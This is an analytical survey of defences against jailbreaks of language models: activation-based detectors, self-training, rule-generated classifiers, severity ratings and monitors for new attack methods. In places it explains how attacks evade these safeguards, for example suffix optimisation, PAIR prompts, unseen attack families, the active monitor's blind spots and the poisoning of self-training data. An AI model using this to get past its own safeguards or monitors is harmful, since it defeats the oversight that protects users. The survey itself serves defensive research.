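RTV measures how closely a prompt's activations align with the direction associated with refusing in the model's activations. It does this at three layers for each of the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers. It compares these numbers with the patterns for 100 harmless and 100 plainly harmful prompts, and flags a prompt that fits neither group. It leaves plainly harmful requests to the model's own refusal training. Because RTV needs no examples of jailbreaks, it can't become outdated in quite the same way as a detector trained on them.

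Derya and Sunar think RTV is hard to evade because the attacker's two aims conflict. The attack has to weaken the model's tendency to refuse and also keep RTV's measurements similar to those of a harmless prompt. Their attacks could usually make the model comply, but rarely without RTV detecting them.

The attack on RTV took an average of 515 optimisation steps per prompt, compared with 40 for the attack that had succeeded against JBShield 53% of the time. This is the 13-fold increase that the paper reports. Most of the steps against RTV went into failed attempts, so the number of steps per success is more informative. Dividing the steps by the success rate gives about 74 steps per success against JBShield and 7,350 against RTV, roughly 100 times as many.

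Both ratios depend partly on the researchers' decision to stop each attempt after 600 steps. A higher limit would have raised the average number of steps per prompt and might have produced more successes, though perhaps not many, since the successful attempts took only 181 steps on average. Each step is a computation on a copy of the model, not a prompt sent to a service, so the provider wouldn't see it. Whether 7,350 steps is too many depends on how much computing power the attacker has and what the answer is worth to them.

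The test covered one model, Llama-3-8B, and attacks that add an optimised suffix to a request. Derya and Sunar leave open whether RTV would withstand attackers who can manipulate the model's embeddings directly. Detection also depended on the false-positive rate allowed. On the attack that had beaten JBShield, RTV caught all 164 prompts at a 5% false-positive rate but only 81% at 1%.

The more serious problem is that an attacker doesn't have to use a suffix. RTV missed 42% of ordinary PAIR prompts, which nobody had adapted to evade it. Not all of those would have worked on the model, but an attacker facing RTV would have good reason to try PAIR before running thousands of steps to find a suffix. The 7% figure covers only one kind of attack, so it doesn't show what the catch rate would be once attackers could choose between families.

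### Why no set of guardrails is perfect

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) gives a mathematical argument that there will always be another attack variant that works. If so, we might expect every detector to fail eventually. The paper appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026, and Vassilev's employer, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), presents it as a proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt.

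The proof adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement about numbers. Vassilev uses a later version by Chaitin, which concerns the length of computer programs. It runs as follows:

1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because adding harmless text to the longest one would produce a longer one.
2. Choose a number n. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. So for infinitely many forbidden prompts x, it is true that every program that outputs x is longer than n bits.
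3. Suppose that a checker, meaning any system of guardrails, could verify this statement for some x. Then we could write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof.
4. This program is short. Apart from a fixed part, it only has to contain the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits. If the fixed part has 10,000 bits and n is a million, the program has about 10,020 bits.
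5. But the program outputs x, and x was supposed to need a program of more than a million bits. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement.

Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. A second theorem extends the result to real systems, where prompt length is limited. A defender could then, in principle, check every possible prompt, but Vassilev notes that Earth doesn't have enough resources to do it.

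The theorem is clearer than its application to jailbreaks. The checker can't verify a statement about the length of the shortest program that produces the prompt, but a detector doesn't need to know that length to flag the prompt as harmful. Having infinitely many forbidden prompts isn't a problem in itself either, because one short rule can cover them all. A finite filter that blocks everything stops every jailbreak, so the conclusion can hold only for guardrails that also let people use the model.

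Vassilev's informal argument about ambiguity is more convincing for such guardrails. A question about how people break the encryption that banks use could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief. If all three type the same words, a filter that receives only those words has to treat them alike. It will either block some harmless users or let some harmful ones through.

Even if we accept the conclusion, it means only that a successful prompt exists. It doesn't tell us how often attackers will find one, or how much effort or money they will need. In the variant formula, a prompt with a catch rate of zero has no effect on the total while its share of attempts is also zero. Vassilev makes the related point that the proof doesn't show how to construct such a prompt. Updating the guardrails can still help, because prompts that worked against the old ones may fail against the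 new ones.

In NIST's release, Vassilev therefore recommends constant searching for new attacks, continuous updates, and preparations to limit the damage when an attack succeeds, until "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". Neither the paper nor the release estimates what this would cost a defender. The theorem applies equally to a new detector and one that has been in use for a year, so it can't explain why a catch rate would fall over time. For the rate to fall, attackers have to find prompts that the detector misses, and enough attackers have to start using those prompts.

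## Retraining detectors and deciding what to fix first

A developer can update a detector much faster than the model it protects. Piet and colleagues point out that retraining a frontier model is slow and expensive, so its safety training is often months or more behind the latest jailbreaks. Their detector is small enough to retrain every week. Getting the labels is harder, because a service may receive millions of prompts a week, and a person or a program has to decide which are jailbreaks before a detector can learn from them.

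### How self-training works

Self-training leaves nearly all of the labelling to the detector. The version that Piet and colleagues used has four steps:

1. People label all the prompts from the first month, and the developer trains the detector on them.
2. The detector labels every prompt that arrives during the next week.
3. The developer adds these prompts to the training set and treats the detector's labels as correct.
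4. The developer retrains the detector on the whole set and goes back to step 2.

At a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1%, the detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks without retraining and 99.7% with weekly self-training, which reduced misses from 42 to 3 per 1,000 jailbreaks. It also caught 99.7% when retrained weekly on human labels, so having people check every prompt made no measurable difference. Retraining also reduced the variation in true positive rate (TPR) between runs from about two percentage points to less than a tenth of a point.

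The method works here because the detector makes few mistakes on the next week's prompts. The dataset has about 90 jailbreaks a week, so a detector that misses 0.3% of them mislabels roughly one a month. The training set is therefore almost the same as a human-labelled one.

It also helps that jailbreaks in this dataset change slowly. Suppose a role-play template changes a little every month. A detector trained only on the February version may not recognise the December one, but it will probably recognise the March version. The March prompts it labels correctly then become training examples that help it recognise the April version, and so on. When Piet and colleagues looked only at the last month of data, retraining monthly worked as well as retraining weekly.

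### When self-training falls short

These good results depend on a full month of human labels at the start. The table compares these results with those from other set-ups. Each figure comes from a single run, except those in the first two rows.

| Set-up | FPR | TPR without retraining | TPR with human labels | TPR with self-assigned labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month labelled at the start, weekly retraining | 0.1% | 95.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
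| Same | 1% | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week labelled at the start, weekly retraining | 0.3% | 95.5% | 99.8% | 97.3% |
| Same | 1% | 98.0% | 99.8% | 97.5% |
| One week labelled at the start, monthly retraining | 0.3% | 95.5% | 99.8% | 95.6% |
| Same | 1% | 98.0% | 99.8% | 96.7% |
| One week labelled at the start, retraining every two months | 0.3% | 95.5% | 99.6% | 95.5% |
| Same | 1% | 98.0% | 99.7% | 96.3% |

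With one week of labels, self-training did slightly worse than no retraining at a 1% FPR (97.5% against 98.0%). This difference could easily be chance, given how much the detector without retraining varied between runs, and self-training did better at a 0.3% FPR. The gap between self-assigned and human labels is more convincing, because it appears in all six rows that start from one week of labels and is larger when retraining is less frequent. The self-trained detector also couldn't reach a 0.1% FPR when it started from one week of labels.

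With human labels, starting with one week of data worked as well as starting with a month, so the small initial dataset isn't a problem in itself. More likely, a detector trained on so little data makes more labelling mistakes, and these mistakes stay in the training set.

Retraining also takes more compute over time, because each round uses all the data collected so far. If the same number of prompts arrives every week, running the process for twice as long takes about four times as much training in total. Piet and colleagues tried to reduce the amount of training by keeping only the prompts that the detector was least certain about, since these seemed most likely to contain something new. At a 1% FPR, the TPR fell from 99.8% with all the data to 97.8% with half of it and 96.8% with a tenth. Without retraining, the detector would have done about as well as it did with these smaller sets,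 or better.

This makes sense if the detector most often mislabels the prompts it is uncertain about. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 labels are wrong, all of them among the 100 most uncertain prompts. Then 1% of the labels are wrong if the detector trains on everything, but 10% are wrong if it trains on only those 100 prompts. The result isn't evidence against asking people to label the uncertain prompts, because in this experiment the detector labelled them itself.

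Detectors that need less compute gained less from self-training too. TinyLlama, a model about a third of the size, improved only from 93.5% to 94.6% at a 1% FPR. A version that kept the larger model fixed and trained only a classifier on top of it fell from 96.4% to 95.6%. Both reached at least 99.7% with human labels, so they could learn the new jailbreaks when the labels were correct.

### Why a detector can't learn an attack that it labels benign

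Self-training can make a detector more confident about a mistake. Suppose 100 prompts of a new jailbreak variant arrive in one week, and the detector labels a prompt as a jailbreak if its score is above 0.5. Small differences in wording put 40 prompts above 0.5 and 60 below. The detector is then retrained on these labels. If it can't learn a pattern in the wording differences, it fits the labels best by scoring all 100 prompts near 0.4, the share it labelled as jailbreaks. That score is below 0.5, so the following week it labels nearly every prompt of this variant benign.

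If 60 of the prompts had scored above 0.5, the score would have moved towards 0.6, and the detector would have caught nearly all of them the following week. In this simple model, self-training improves detection of variants that the detector already catches more than half the time and worsens detection of the rest. A real detector also learns from related examples, so the turning point won't be exactly one half. But the simple model shows why self-training can keep up with gradual changes and still fail when a very different variant appears.

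Piet and colleagues tested their detector on AutoDAN and GCG, two attack families that were missing from its data. They combined 32 AutoDAN suffixes and 24 GCG suffixes with 50 harmful requests each. Among the prompts that produced harmful answers, the detector caught 10% from AutoDAN and 14% from GCG. If these prompts had arrived in ordinary traffic, most would have entered the training set labeled benign, so Piet and colleagues suggest adding a separate monitor for new attacks. The test didn't include retraining on these prompts, so it doesn't show that self-training would have made detection worse.

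Their dataset is also unlikely to reveal how badly benign prompts mislabelled as jailbreaks could contaminate the training set, because about one in six of its prompts is a jailbreak, which is probably far more than in ordinary traffic. At an FPR of 0.1% on that dataset, the detector would mislabel about one benign prompt as a jailbreak every two weeks, while correctly labelling about 180 jailbreaks. In the earlier example of a service with 1,000 jailbreaks per million prompts, the same FPR would add 999 benign prompts to the training set as jailbreaks, alongside 950 real ones, so more than half of the examples labelled as jailbreaks would be harmless.

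The developer could use a stricter threshold so that fewer harmless prompts are labeled as jailbreaks, which would exclude most of them, but more real jailbreaks would then be labeled benign, probably including most of the new variants. The developer could also leave out all prompts with middling scores, but the detector has the most to learn from those. It's therefore unclear how well self-training would work at the scale of a large chatbot.

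Self-training also gives attackers some influence over the training data, since their prompts become part of it. Piet and colleagues didn't test how much damage deliberate manipulation would do.

### Training on a few examples

Once somebody notices a new jailbreak, the developer can train on confirmed examples of it instead of relying on the detector's own labels. Peng and colleagues proposed a method of this kind in 2024, called *Rapid Response*, which aims to act after a handful of examples, before the jailbreak spreads widely.

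A handful of examples isn't much to train on, but a language model can write variations of them. Five examples with 200 variations each give 1,000 training prompts. These are useful only if they differ in the ways that real attackers' prompts will differ. If all five examples are film scripts and the variations keep that format, the detector may just learn to flag scripts.

This approach should therefore work better for attacks that reuse a long template than for attacks like TAP, whose prompts vary much more.

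The developer also needs harmless prompts that resemble the new jailbreak. Otherwise the detector can fit the new examples by flagging everything with the same framing, and people who want help with an actual film script will get more refusals. Tuning the detector to one family of jailbreaks can also lower its catch rate on others, as the experiments with MTK showed, so the developer has to retest it on older attacks before releasing the update.

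### Generating training data from written rules

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, start from written rules about what is allowed and forbidden. A language model uses the rules to generate synthetic examples, and the developer trains the classifiers on them. To update a classifier, the developer changes the rules or the instructions for generating examples, then generates the data again. Anthropic followed these classifiers with Constitutional Classifiers++ in January 2026.

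Anthropic's published categories for the cybersecurity classifiers of Claude Fable 5 show how detailed such rules can be. Developing or debugging malware is prohibited, but reverse engineering it is considered benign. Penetration testing, in which security professionals attack a system with permission, counts as "high-risk dual use", and Anthropic expects to block it until it can better limit access to people it knows to be legitimate. Pairs such as malware development and malware analysis are useful in training because they share most of their vocabulary but differ in the user's goal.

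Rules also make it easier to deal with labels that change. Under Anthropic's categories, a request to find a software vulnerability is high-risk if other widely available models couldn't easily find it, and low-risk if they could. The right label for a prompt can change when another company releases a better model, but Piet and colleagues assume a prompt's label never changes. A developer who uses self-training would have to find the affected prompts in the old data and relabel them, whereas a developer who starts from rules can revise one rule and generate new data.

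Because the rules define the forbidden content, the developer can cover a new topic without examples of a new jailbreak. A new disguise for an old topic is harder to catch, because if none of the synthetic prompts use it, a classifier that doesn't also check the response may miss it.

Kumari reports that, in Anthropic's tests with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, Constitutional Classifiers reduced the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%, which means they stopped around 95% of the attacks that would have worked without them. This was a strong result at the time of the test, but it doesn't show how many harmless requests the classifiers blocked or how long the result would last. Even with a 4.4% average, one variant could have succeeded nearly every time if it made up only a small part of the test.

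Piet and colleagues criticise Constitutional Classifiers for not addressing drift. This is fair for any fixed version, since a developer can't learn from written rules alone that attackers have changed their methods. Written rules offer an advantage once somebody has noticed the change and can describe it.

The table summarises what the three methods require and where their costs are likely to arise.

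| Method | What the developer needs beforehand | Likely source of false refusals | Main computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-training | Human labels for enough early traffic, and new attacks that resemble old ones | Benign prompts that the detector labelled as jailbreaks | Labelling all traffic and retraining on a growing dataset |
| Training on a few examples | Confirmed examples of the new attack | Harmless prompts with the same wording or framing | Writing variations and retraining |
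| Generating data from rules | A clear account of what is allowed, plus any disguises that the examples should include | Harmless requests close to a forbidden topic | Generating and checking a new dataset, then retraining |

The computation needed to run a detector depends on its size and on whether it checks responses as well as prompts. A developer can reduce it by having a small detector check every prompt and pass only suspicious ones to a large detector. If the small detector uses 1 unit of computation per prompt, the large one uses 100, and 5% of prompts go through both, the average is 6 units per prompt instead of 100. However, jailbreaks that the small detector classifies as safe never reach the large one.

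### How many attacks get through while the developer waits

The cost of a slow update depends on how often attackers use the new variant in the meantime. If n is the number of attempts per day, s is the share that would succeed with no detector in place, c is the detector's catch rate on those, and W is the number of days before the fix, then

successful attacks that get through = n × s × (1 − c) × W.

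Suppose attackers try a new variant 200 times a day. Half of the attempts would succeed without the detector, and the detector catches 12% of those. Then 200 × 0.5 × 0.88 = 88 attacks succeed every day.

Suppose also that the developer retrains every seven days and that the variant is equally likely to appear at any point in the week. The average wait for retraining is then 3.5 days, during which about 308 attacks get through. If the developer retrains every 30 days, the average wait is 15 days and 1,320 attacks get through. Both figures assume that the next retraining fixes the problem completely.

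That assumption won't hold if the developer relies on self-training. The detector catches only 12% of these attacks, so it will probably label most of the new prompts benign, and retraining on those labels may make things worse. If the catch rate stays at 12%, another 2,640 attacks get through every 30 days no matter how often the developer retrains. For the fix to work, somebody has to notice the variant and label it correctly, and the wait includes the time this takes.

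| Situation | Average wait | Attacks that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly retraining, developer notices immediately | 3.5 days | 308 |
| Monthly retraining, developer notices immediately | 15 days | 1,320 |
| Weekly retraining, developer notices after 20 days | 23.5 days | 2,068 |
| Monthly retraining, developer notices after 20 days | 35 days | 3,080 |
| No detector update, new model fixes it after 90 days | 90 days | 7,920 |

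Switching from monthly to weekly retraining prevents 1,012 attacks whether the developer notices new jailbreaks immediately or after weeks. This is 77% of the total when the developer notices immediately, but only 33% when noticing takes weeks. A developer who takes weeks would therefore gain more by finding new jailbreaks sooner than by retraining more often.

The example also assumes a constant 200 attempts a day. If the variant becomes popular and attempts double every week, 4,312 attacks get through in the first three weeks instead of 1,848. If retraining raises the catch rate only to 90%, ten attacks still get through every day, and in a month that is almost as many as got through during the 3.5-day wait.

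The fix may also block more harmless prompts. On a service that receives a million harmless prompts a day, an update that raises the FPR by 0.01 percentage points blocks 100 more of them daily, slightly more than the 88 attacks that the update could stop.

### Learning about a jailbreak from somebody else

Developers can learn about jailbreaks from external researchers as well as from their own traffic. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues that these researchers need effective channels for reporting what they find. It notes that even the most advanced models have had universal jailbreaks, including one that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks for Fable 5 through Anthropic's program on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws.

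Companies can also warn each other. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in 2023. The Forum's *Progress Update* says that member firms have shared information under an arrangement that covers vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and it lists jailbreaks among the examples of what they may share. A company warned of a jailbreak before attackers try it on its model could have a fix ready before any attacks get through.

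Better reporting will also leave developers with more jailbreaks to deal with at once, so they will need a way to decide which to fix first. Counting the attacks that get through isn't enough, because some successful attacks are far more harmful than others.

### The draft Jailbreak Rating Framework

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a framework for rating jailbreaks that get past a model's cybersecurity safeguards. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, published by Tom's Hardware, describes it as loosely comparable to CVSS, the standard system for rating the severity of software vulnerabilities. The Forum wants companies to be able to use the same scale when they decide what to patch.

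Each jailbreak gets four scores, each from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope measure how serious it is, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure how likely attackers are to use it. The table shows what the lowest and highest scores mean.

| Factor | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Adds nothing to what existing models and tools can do | Gives the attacker about what a model without safeguards could do in a cyberattack |
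| Capability scope | Works for only one action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without a redesign |
| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to guide the model | Lets a novice run an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Takes a lot of money, special access or specialised infrastructure to find | Anyone can look it up |

The scores combine into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most because, according to Tom's Hardware, it limits how far the other scores can raise or lower the rating.

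Simply adding the scores would sometimes be misleading. Suppose one jailbreak is a public template that gets a model to help overload one website, which attackers can already pay others to do. It scores 0 for capability gain, 0 for scope, 3 for deployment and 3 for discovery. Another takes an expert and a lot of money to find and use, but gets a model to find new vulnerabilities and write malware as well as it would without safeguards. It scores 3, 3, 0 and 0. Both total 6, although the second is clearly more dangerous. Giving priority to capability gain ranks the second higher.

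A jailbreak with a capability gain of 0 can still be harmful. The Forum believes developers should handle such cases through their usual policies and ordinary cybersecurity ratings.

Anthropic had published a similar draft in July 2026. It also has four factors and measures capability gain against the tools available at the time. The result is a level from 0 to 4, each several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the level is 0 regardless of the other factors. Tom's Hardware calls the two drafts strikingly similar, but has no confirmation that Anthropic helped write the Forum's version.

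In Anthropic's draft, reviewers can raise the calculated level but not lower it. One reason to raise it is that the jailbreak exploits a basic capability of the model that will take a long time to patch. The wait in the exposure formula is then long no matter how often the developer retrains the detector. Reviewers can also raise the level if a jailbreak becomes much more dangerous when combined with other unfixed ones.

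### When a rating changes without a fix

Both drafts compare a jailbreak with the tools available at the time, so its rating can change even if the jailbreak and the detector stay the same. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. The flaw became public in December 2021, and a jailbreak that made a model find it that month would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would now rate level 0 because every vulnerability scanner detects Log4Shell.

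So a detector can keep missing the same share of attacks while those attacks become less important. But an exploit that used to produce only beginner-level code could become much more serious if it also works on a newer, more capable model. A developer therefore can't rate a known jailbreak only once.

The discovery score gives developers a reason to fix public jailbreaks first, since anyone can find them. This makes sense if the jailbreaks are otherwise equally serious, but the four scores don't account for how much worse the fix might make the detector at catching other attacks.

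The ratings also apply only to cyber jailbreaks, and the Forum is still testing the framework. It is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and, as Tom's Hardware notes, advises against relying on the system in the meantime.

A developer with good traffic data might not need the likelihood scores. Suppose variant B leads to 88 successful attacks a day and variant C leads to one. If both fixes take the same time and work equally well, the developer should fix C first only if one attack with C does more than 88 times as much harm as one with B. Capability gain and scope help the developer compare the harm. Ease of deployment and discovery mostly predict the number of attacks, which the developer has already counted, so including them would count the same thing twice. They are more useful for a jailbreak that a researcher has reported but attackers haven't started using.

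## Noticing attacks that no training set contains

Developers can only retrain on, rate or fix a jailbreak that somebody has noticed. The detector's output doesn't reveal the jailbreaks it misses, because they look the same in the logs as harmless prompts. Developers therefore need some other sign that a detector is out of date. They can look for prompts that make the model do harmful things, or check whether recent attacks still resemble the methods they have recorded.

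### Testing what a prompt does

Piet and colleagues built what they call an active monitor to run alongside their weekly retrained detector. The monitor ignores whether a prompt resembles earlier attacks. Instead, it takes the part of the prompt that may be an exploit, combines it with other harmful requests, and checks whether a model answers them. It works as follows:

1. OpenAI's moderation service checks the model's response to every prompt. The monitor keeps only the prompts that led to a harmful response.
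2. A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, separates each of these prompts into exploit and payload, and replaces the payload with a placeholder.
3. The monitor puts ten other harmful requests in the placeholder, one at a time, and Mistral-7B answers each version. Each request should produce a different kind of harm, such as violence or self-harm.
4. The moderation service checks the ten answers. If they contain at least five different kinds of harm, the monitor labels the prompt a jailbreak.

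The last step counts kinds of harm because a count of harmful answers would be misleading. Suppose a user submits a long, violent story and asks for the next chapter. When the monitor replaces that request with one for malware, the model may continue the story anyway. If it does this for all ten new requests, every answer is harmful, but the only kind of harm is violence, so the score is 1. A universal jailbreak makes the model answer whatever request it contains, so its score could be as high as 10. If the original prompt was a plain harmful request that the model should have refused, it contains no exploit to reuse, and most of the new requests will fail.

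The table compares the monitor with the retrained detector. The first two rows cover the main dataset, at an FPR of 1%. The other rows cover AutoDAN and GCG, the two automated attack families missing from the detector's training data.

| Jailbreaks tested | Active monitor | Retrained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Main dataset, all attempts | 81.5% | 99.8% |
| Main dataset, attempts that produced harmful answers | 95.9% | not reported |
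| AutoDAN, all attempts | 40% | 9% |
| AutoDAN, attempts that produced harmful answers | 51% | 10% |
| GCG, all attempts | 59% | 12% |
| GCG, attempts that produced harmful answers | 79% | 14% |

The monitor is worse on familiar jailbreaks and much better on unfamiliar ones, though it still missed about half of the successful AutoDAN prompts. Piet and colleagues attribute these misses to the second step, because GPT-4o-mini has trouble finding the exploit when part of the prompt is nonsense. In a separate test on other jailbreaks, the model correctly separated the exploit from the payload 95% of the time.

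Missing half of the attacks is less of a problem for a monitor than for a filter, because the developer may need only one alarm to learn about a new exploit. If the monitor flags each successful use with probability d, and the uses are independent, the chance of at least one alarm in n uses is

1 − (1 − d)^n.

Five uses have a 97% chance of raising an alarm if d is 51%, and a 41% chance if d is 10%. These figures assume that each use is independent, but repeated uses of one exploit are not really independent. If GPT-4o-mini can't separate a particular suffix from the request, it will probably fail the next time too, and the monitor could miss that suffix however often people use it.

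### What the monitor costs and what it misses

Most of the extra model calls come from the third step, which needs ten new responses for every suspicious prompt. While building their dataset, Piet and colleagues ran about 19,700 real-user prompts through Mistral-7B, and the moderation service flagged about 1,200 of the responses, or 6%. At that rate, a service with a million prompts would have 60,000 left after the first step. Each needs one call to separate the prompt and ten to test it, or 660,000 extra calls in total. Without the first step, the total would be 11 million. A model that refuses more reliably than Mistral-7B would leave fewer prompts to test.

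Analysts' time may be a bigger constraint. In the earlier example of a new variant, 88 successful attacks a day got past the detector. If the monitor flags 51% of them, it raises about 45 alarms a day. On a service that also receives a million harmless prompts a day, a 1% FPR adds 10,000 false alarms. Grouping the alarms by exploit may be the analysts' best chance of finding the 45 real ones, since those would share most of their text. Piet and colleagues think the monitor's FPR may be too high for automatic retraining, and suggest using the monitor to alert analysts to possible threats.

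They did try a version without analysts, in which the monitor checks everything that the retrained detector has passed as benign. This raised the TPR from 99.8% to 99.9% and the FPR from 1% to 1.1%. Of the jailbreaks that the detector had missed, 57% produced harmful responses, and the monitor caught 75% of those. But the detector missed only about seven jailbreaks (0.2% of roughly 3,500), and the percentages are consistent with four harmful responses, of which the monitor caught three. The AutoDAN and GCG results, with more than a thousand prompts each, are much better evidence that the monitor helps.

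The monitor has several blind spots:

- It skips jailbreaks that the model refused. This is intentional, since those attempts did no harm, but the developer doesn't learn which exploits people are trying.
- It may miss a working exploit with a mild payload, because the response isn't harmful enough for the moderation service to flag. Piet and colleagues expect someone to use a popular exploit with a worse payload before long.
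- It misses jailbreaks written for a single request, because they don't work with the other ten.
- It tests exploits on Mistral-7B, which may not be the model that the service runs. Some jailbreaks were so long that they nearly filled Mistral's context window, and it produced little or no answer. A jailbreak that relies on an ability that only a stronger model has could fail the test as well.

The first step also limits how much the monitor can protect users directly. The monitor only examines prompts whose responses the moderation service has already flagged, and a service could block those responses without it. The monitor is useful because it identifies the exploit, which the developer can use to train a detector that stops the next attempt before the model answers. If the moderation service misses the harmful response, the monitor doesn't examine the prompt. This could happen often with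 attacks such as Crescendo, since Llama Guard flagged few of GPT-4o's responses to it in the content-filter tests.

The monitor also flags harmless prompts. One false alarm was a request to summarise a survey about how the media make parents more aware of child abuse. The moderation service reacted to the subject, although the summary contained nothing harmful.

Piet and colleagues found that the monitor performed equally well throughout their ten months of data, while the fixed detector got worse. This makes sense because a new exploit, however it is worded, still has to make a model produce harmful answers.

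### Comparing recent attacks with known methods

A developer can also notice a new attack without waiting for a harmful response. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, published in October 2026, presents Persist-3, which checks whether any known attack method can explain the most recent attack prompts. Its verdict applies to a run of prompts as a whole. In the paper, a "source" is an attack method used against a particular model.

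Persist-3 reduces the model's activations to at most 32 numbers per prompt. For each known source, it calculates the centre and spread of those numbers from a set of example prompts. It can then measure how far a new prompt is from each source, relative to how much that source's prompts normally vary.

A distance is hard to interpret without knowing what is typical, so Persist-3 converts it into a conformal p-value. This is roughly the share of a source's own prompts that are at least as far from its centre as the new prompt. The developer keeps n calibration prompts from the source for this comparison, separate from the ones used to calculate the centre. Then

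p = (1 + number of calibration prompts at least as far away) / (n + 1), and

evidence against the source = −ln p.

Suppose there are 99 calibration prompts and four of them are at least as far away as the new prompt. Then p = (1 + 4) / (99 + 1) = 0.05, and the evidence is −ln 0.05 = 3.0. If 49 were at least as far away, p would be 0.5 and the evidence only 0.7. With 99 calibration prompts, p can't be lower than 0.01, so no single prompt can contribute more than 4.6.

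One prompt with a p-value of 0.05 is weak evidence against a source, because about 5% of prompts that come from that source will have a value that low. Persist-3 therefore averages the evidence against each source over the last ten prompts. If the prompts come from the source, the average should be around 1.

It then takes the smallest of these averages, which belongs to the source that best explains the ten prompts. If this minimum is above a threshold, none of the known sources explains them well. Persist-3 raises an alarm when the minimum stays above the threshold for three prompts in a row, so each decision depends on the last 12 prompts.

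The table shows why the minimum matters. Suppose there are two known sources, A and B, and a prompt from either one has average evidence of 1.0 against its own source and 4.2 against the other. The threshold is 2.56, as in the paper's main test.

| Last ten prompts | Evidence against A | Evidence against B | Minimum | Above 2.56? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten from A | 1.0 | 4.2 | 1.0 | no |
| Six from A, four from B | 2.28 | 2.92 | 2.28 | no |
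| Five from each | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | yes |
| Four from A, six from B | 2.92 | 2.28 | 2.28 | no |
| Ten from B | 4.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | no |
| Ten from a new source | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.1 | yes |

Persist-3 would raise an alarm in every row if high evidence against any one source were enough. The minimum across sources stays low while attackers use A and again once they have switched to B, which the developer already knows about. In the middle of the switch, neither source explains all ten prompts, and the minimum briefly rises above the threshold. It falls again with the next prompt, so Persist-3 doesn't see three crossings in a row and raises no alarm. When attackers use a new source, the minimum stays high.

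### How many new methods it finds

The researchers used eleven attack methods and four models, leaving out one method each time. In the main test, each stream had 500 prompts from a known method followed by 500 from the omitted method. They set the thresholds using only known methods, so that alarms would be raised by no more than 1% of streams from a single known method and no more than 5% of streams that switched between two known methods.

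Persist-3 detected the new method in 45.8% of the streams. Its false alarm rate was zero across 1,835 streams from a single known method and 0.6% across streams that switched between two. SR-DKW, an alternative that uses the whole history instead of the last 12 prompts, detected the new method in 64.8% of the streams. Both detection rates are uncertain because they come from only eleven methods. The 95% intervals are 34% to 63% for Persist-3 and 49% to 79% for SR-DKW.

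SR-DKW takes the largest p-value across the sources for each prompt, after raising it slightly to allow for the limited calibration data. It then updates a running total:

new total = (1 + old total) × (1 + λ(1 − 2p)),

where λ is between 0 and 1. A p-value below 0.5 makes the second factor larger than 1. Suppose λ is 1 and every prompt from a new method has a p-value of 0.3. The total goes from 1.4 to 3.4 to 6.1, and passes 68.7, the threshold in the main test, on the ninth prompt. Persist-3 would keep averaging −ln 0.3 = 1.2 and would never raise an alarm. When the researchers limited SR-DKW to ten prompts, its detection rate fell to 37.7%, so most of its advantage seems to come from accumulating weak evidence.

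A detector with a long memory is also more likely to raise a false alarm by chance as the stream gets longer. In a follow-up test, the researchers kept the thresholds fixed and lengthened the streams from 40 to 1,000 prompts. The share of single-method streams with a false alarm rose from 0% to 14.8% for SR-DKW and from 0.05% to 1.0% for Persist-3. If a service receives 1,000 jailbreaks a day, SR-DKW would raise roughly one false alarm a week and Persist-3 roughly one every 100 days. The main test avoided this problem by setting the thresholds on long streams. A live service's stream has no natural end, so its developer would have to decide when to restart the count.

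Attacks close to a known one are the hardest to recognise as new. If a new method produces the same p-values as a known one, no detector that relies on those p-values can tell them apart. This matters especially for known attack surfaces, where we expect many new variants to be close to old ones.

### Adding a stream monitor to a guardrail

Recognising a new method helps only if the developer acts on it, so the researchers tested a simple response in which the service escalates every prompt after an alarm in the stream, for example to a stricter review. They added each monitor to two existing guardrails, MTK and Prompt Guard 2, and replayed stored attacks on Llama-2. Half of each stream came from a known method and half from a new one.

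| System | Successful attacks escalated | Extra prompts escalated | Successful attacks per 100 extra escalations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK alone | 39.7% | none | none |
| MTK with Persist-3 | 47.1% | 8.0% | 7.3 |
| MTK with SR-DKW | 49.7% | 10.9% | 7.7 |
| Prompt Guard 2 alone | 30.4% | none | none |
| Prompt Guard 2 with Persist-3 | 37.4% | 12.1% | 5.3 |
| Prompt Guard 2 with SR-DKW | 40.0% | 16.1% | 5.8 |

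An attack counts as "successful" if it worked on Llama-2 when the researchers originally ran it. The monitors raised the escalation rate for these attacks by 7 to 10 percentage points. The replay assumes that escalation always prevents the harm and that attackers don't change their behavior.

An increase in attacks caught was almost guaranteed, because escalating more prompts can never reduce the number. A better test is whether the monitors choose prompts better than chance. MTK missed 1,047 successful attacks in streams with 29,200 prompts. If it flagged 62% of those prompts, as it did in streams of known attacks, about 11,000 were left. Picking from these at random would have caught about 9.5 successful attacks per 100 prompts picked, which is more than either monitor caught. The same estimate for Prompt Guard 2 is 6.1, again slightly more. These comparisons are rough, because the guardrails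 may have flagged fewer prompts in streams with a new method, which would make the random figures lower. Still, the replay isn't good evidence that recognising new methods helps to find the dangerous prompts.

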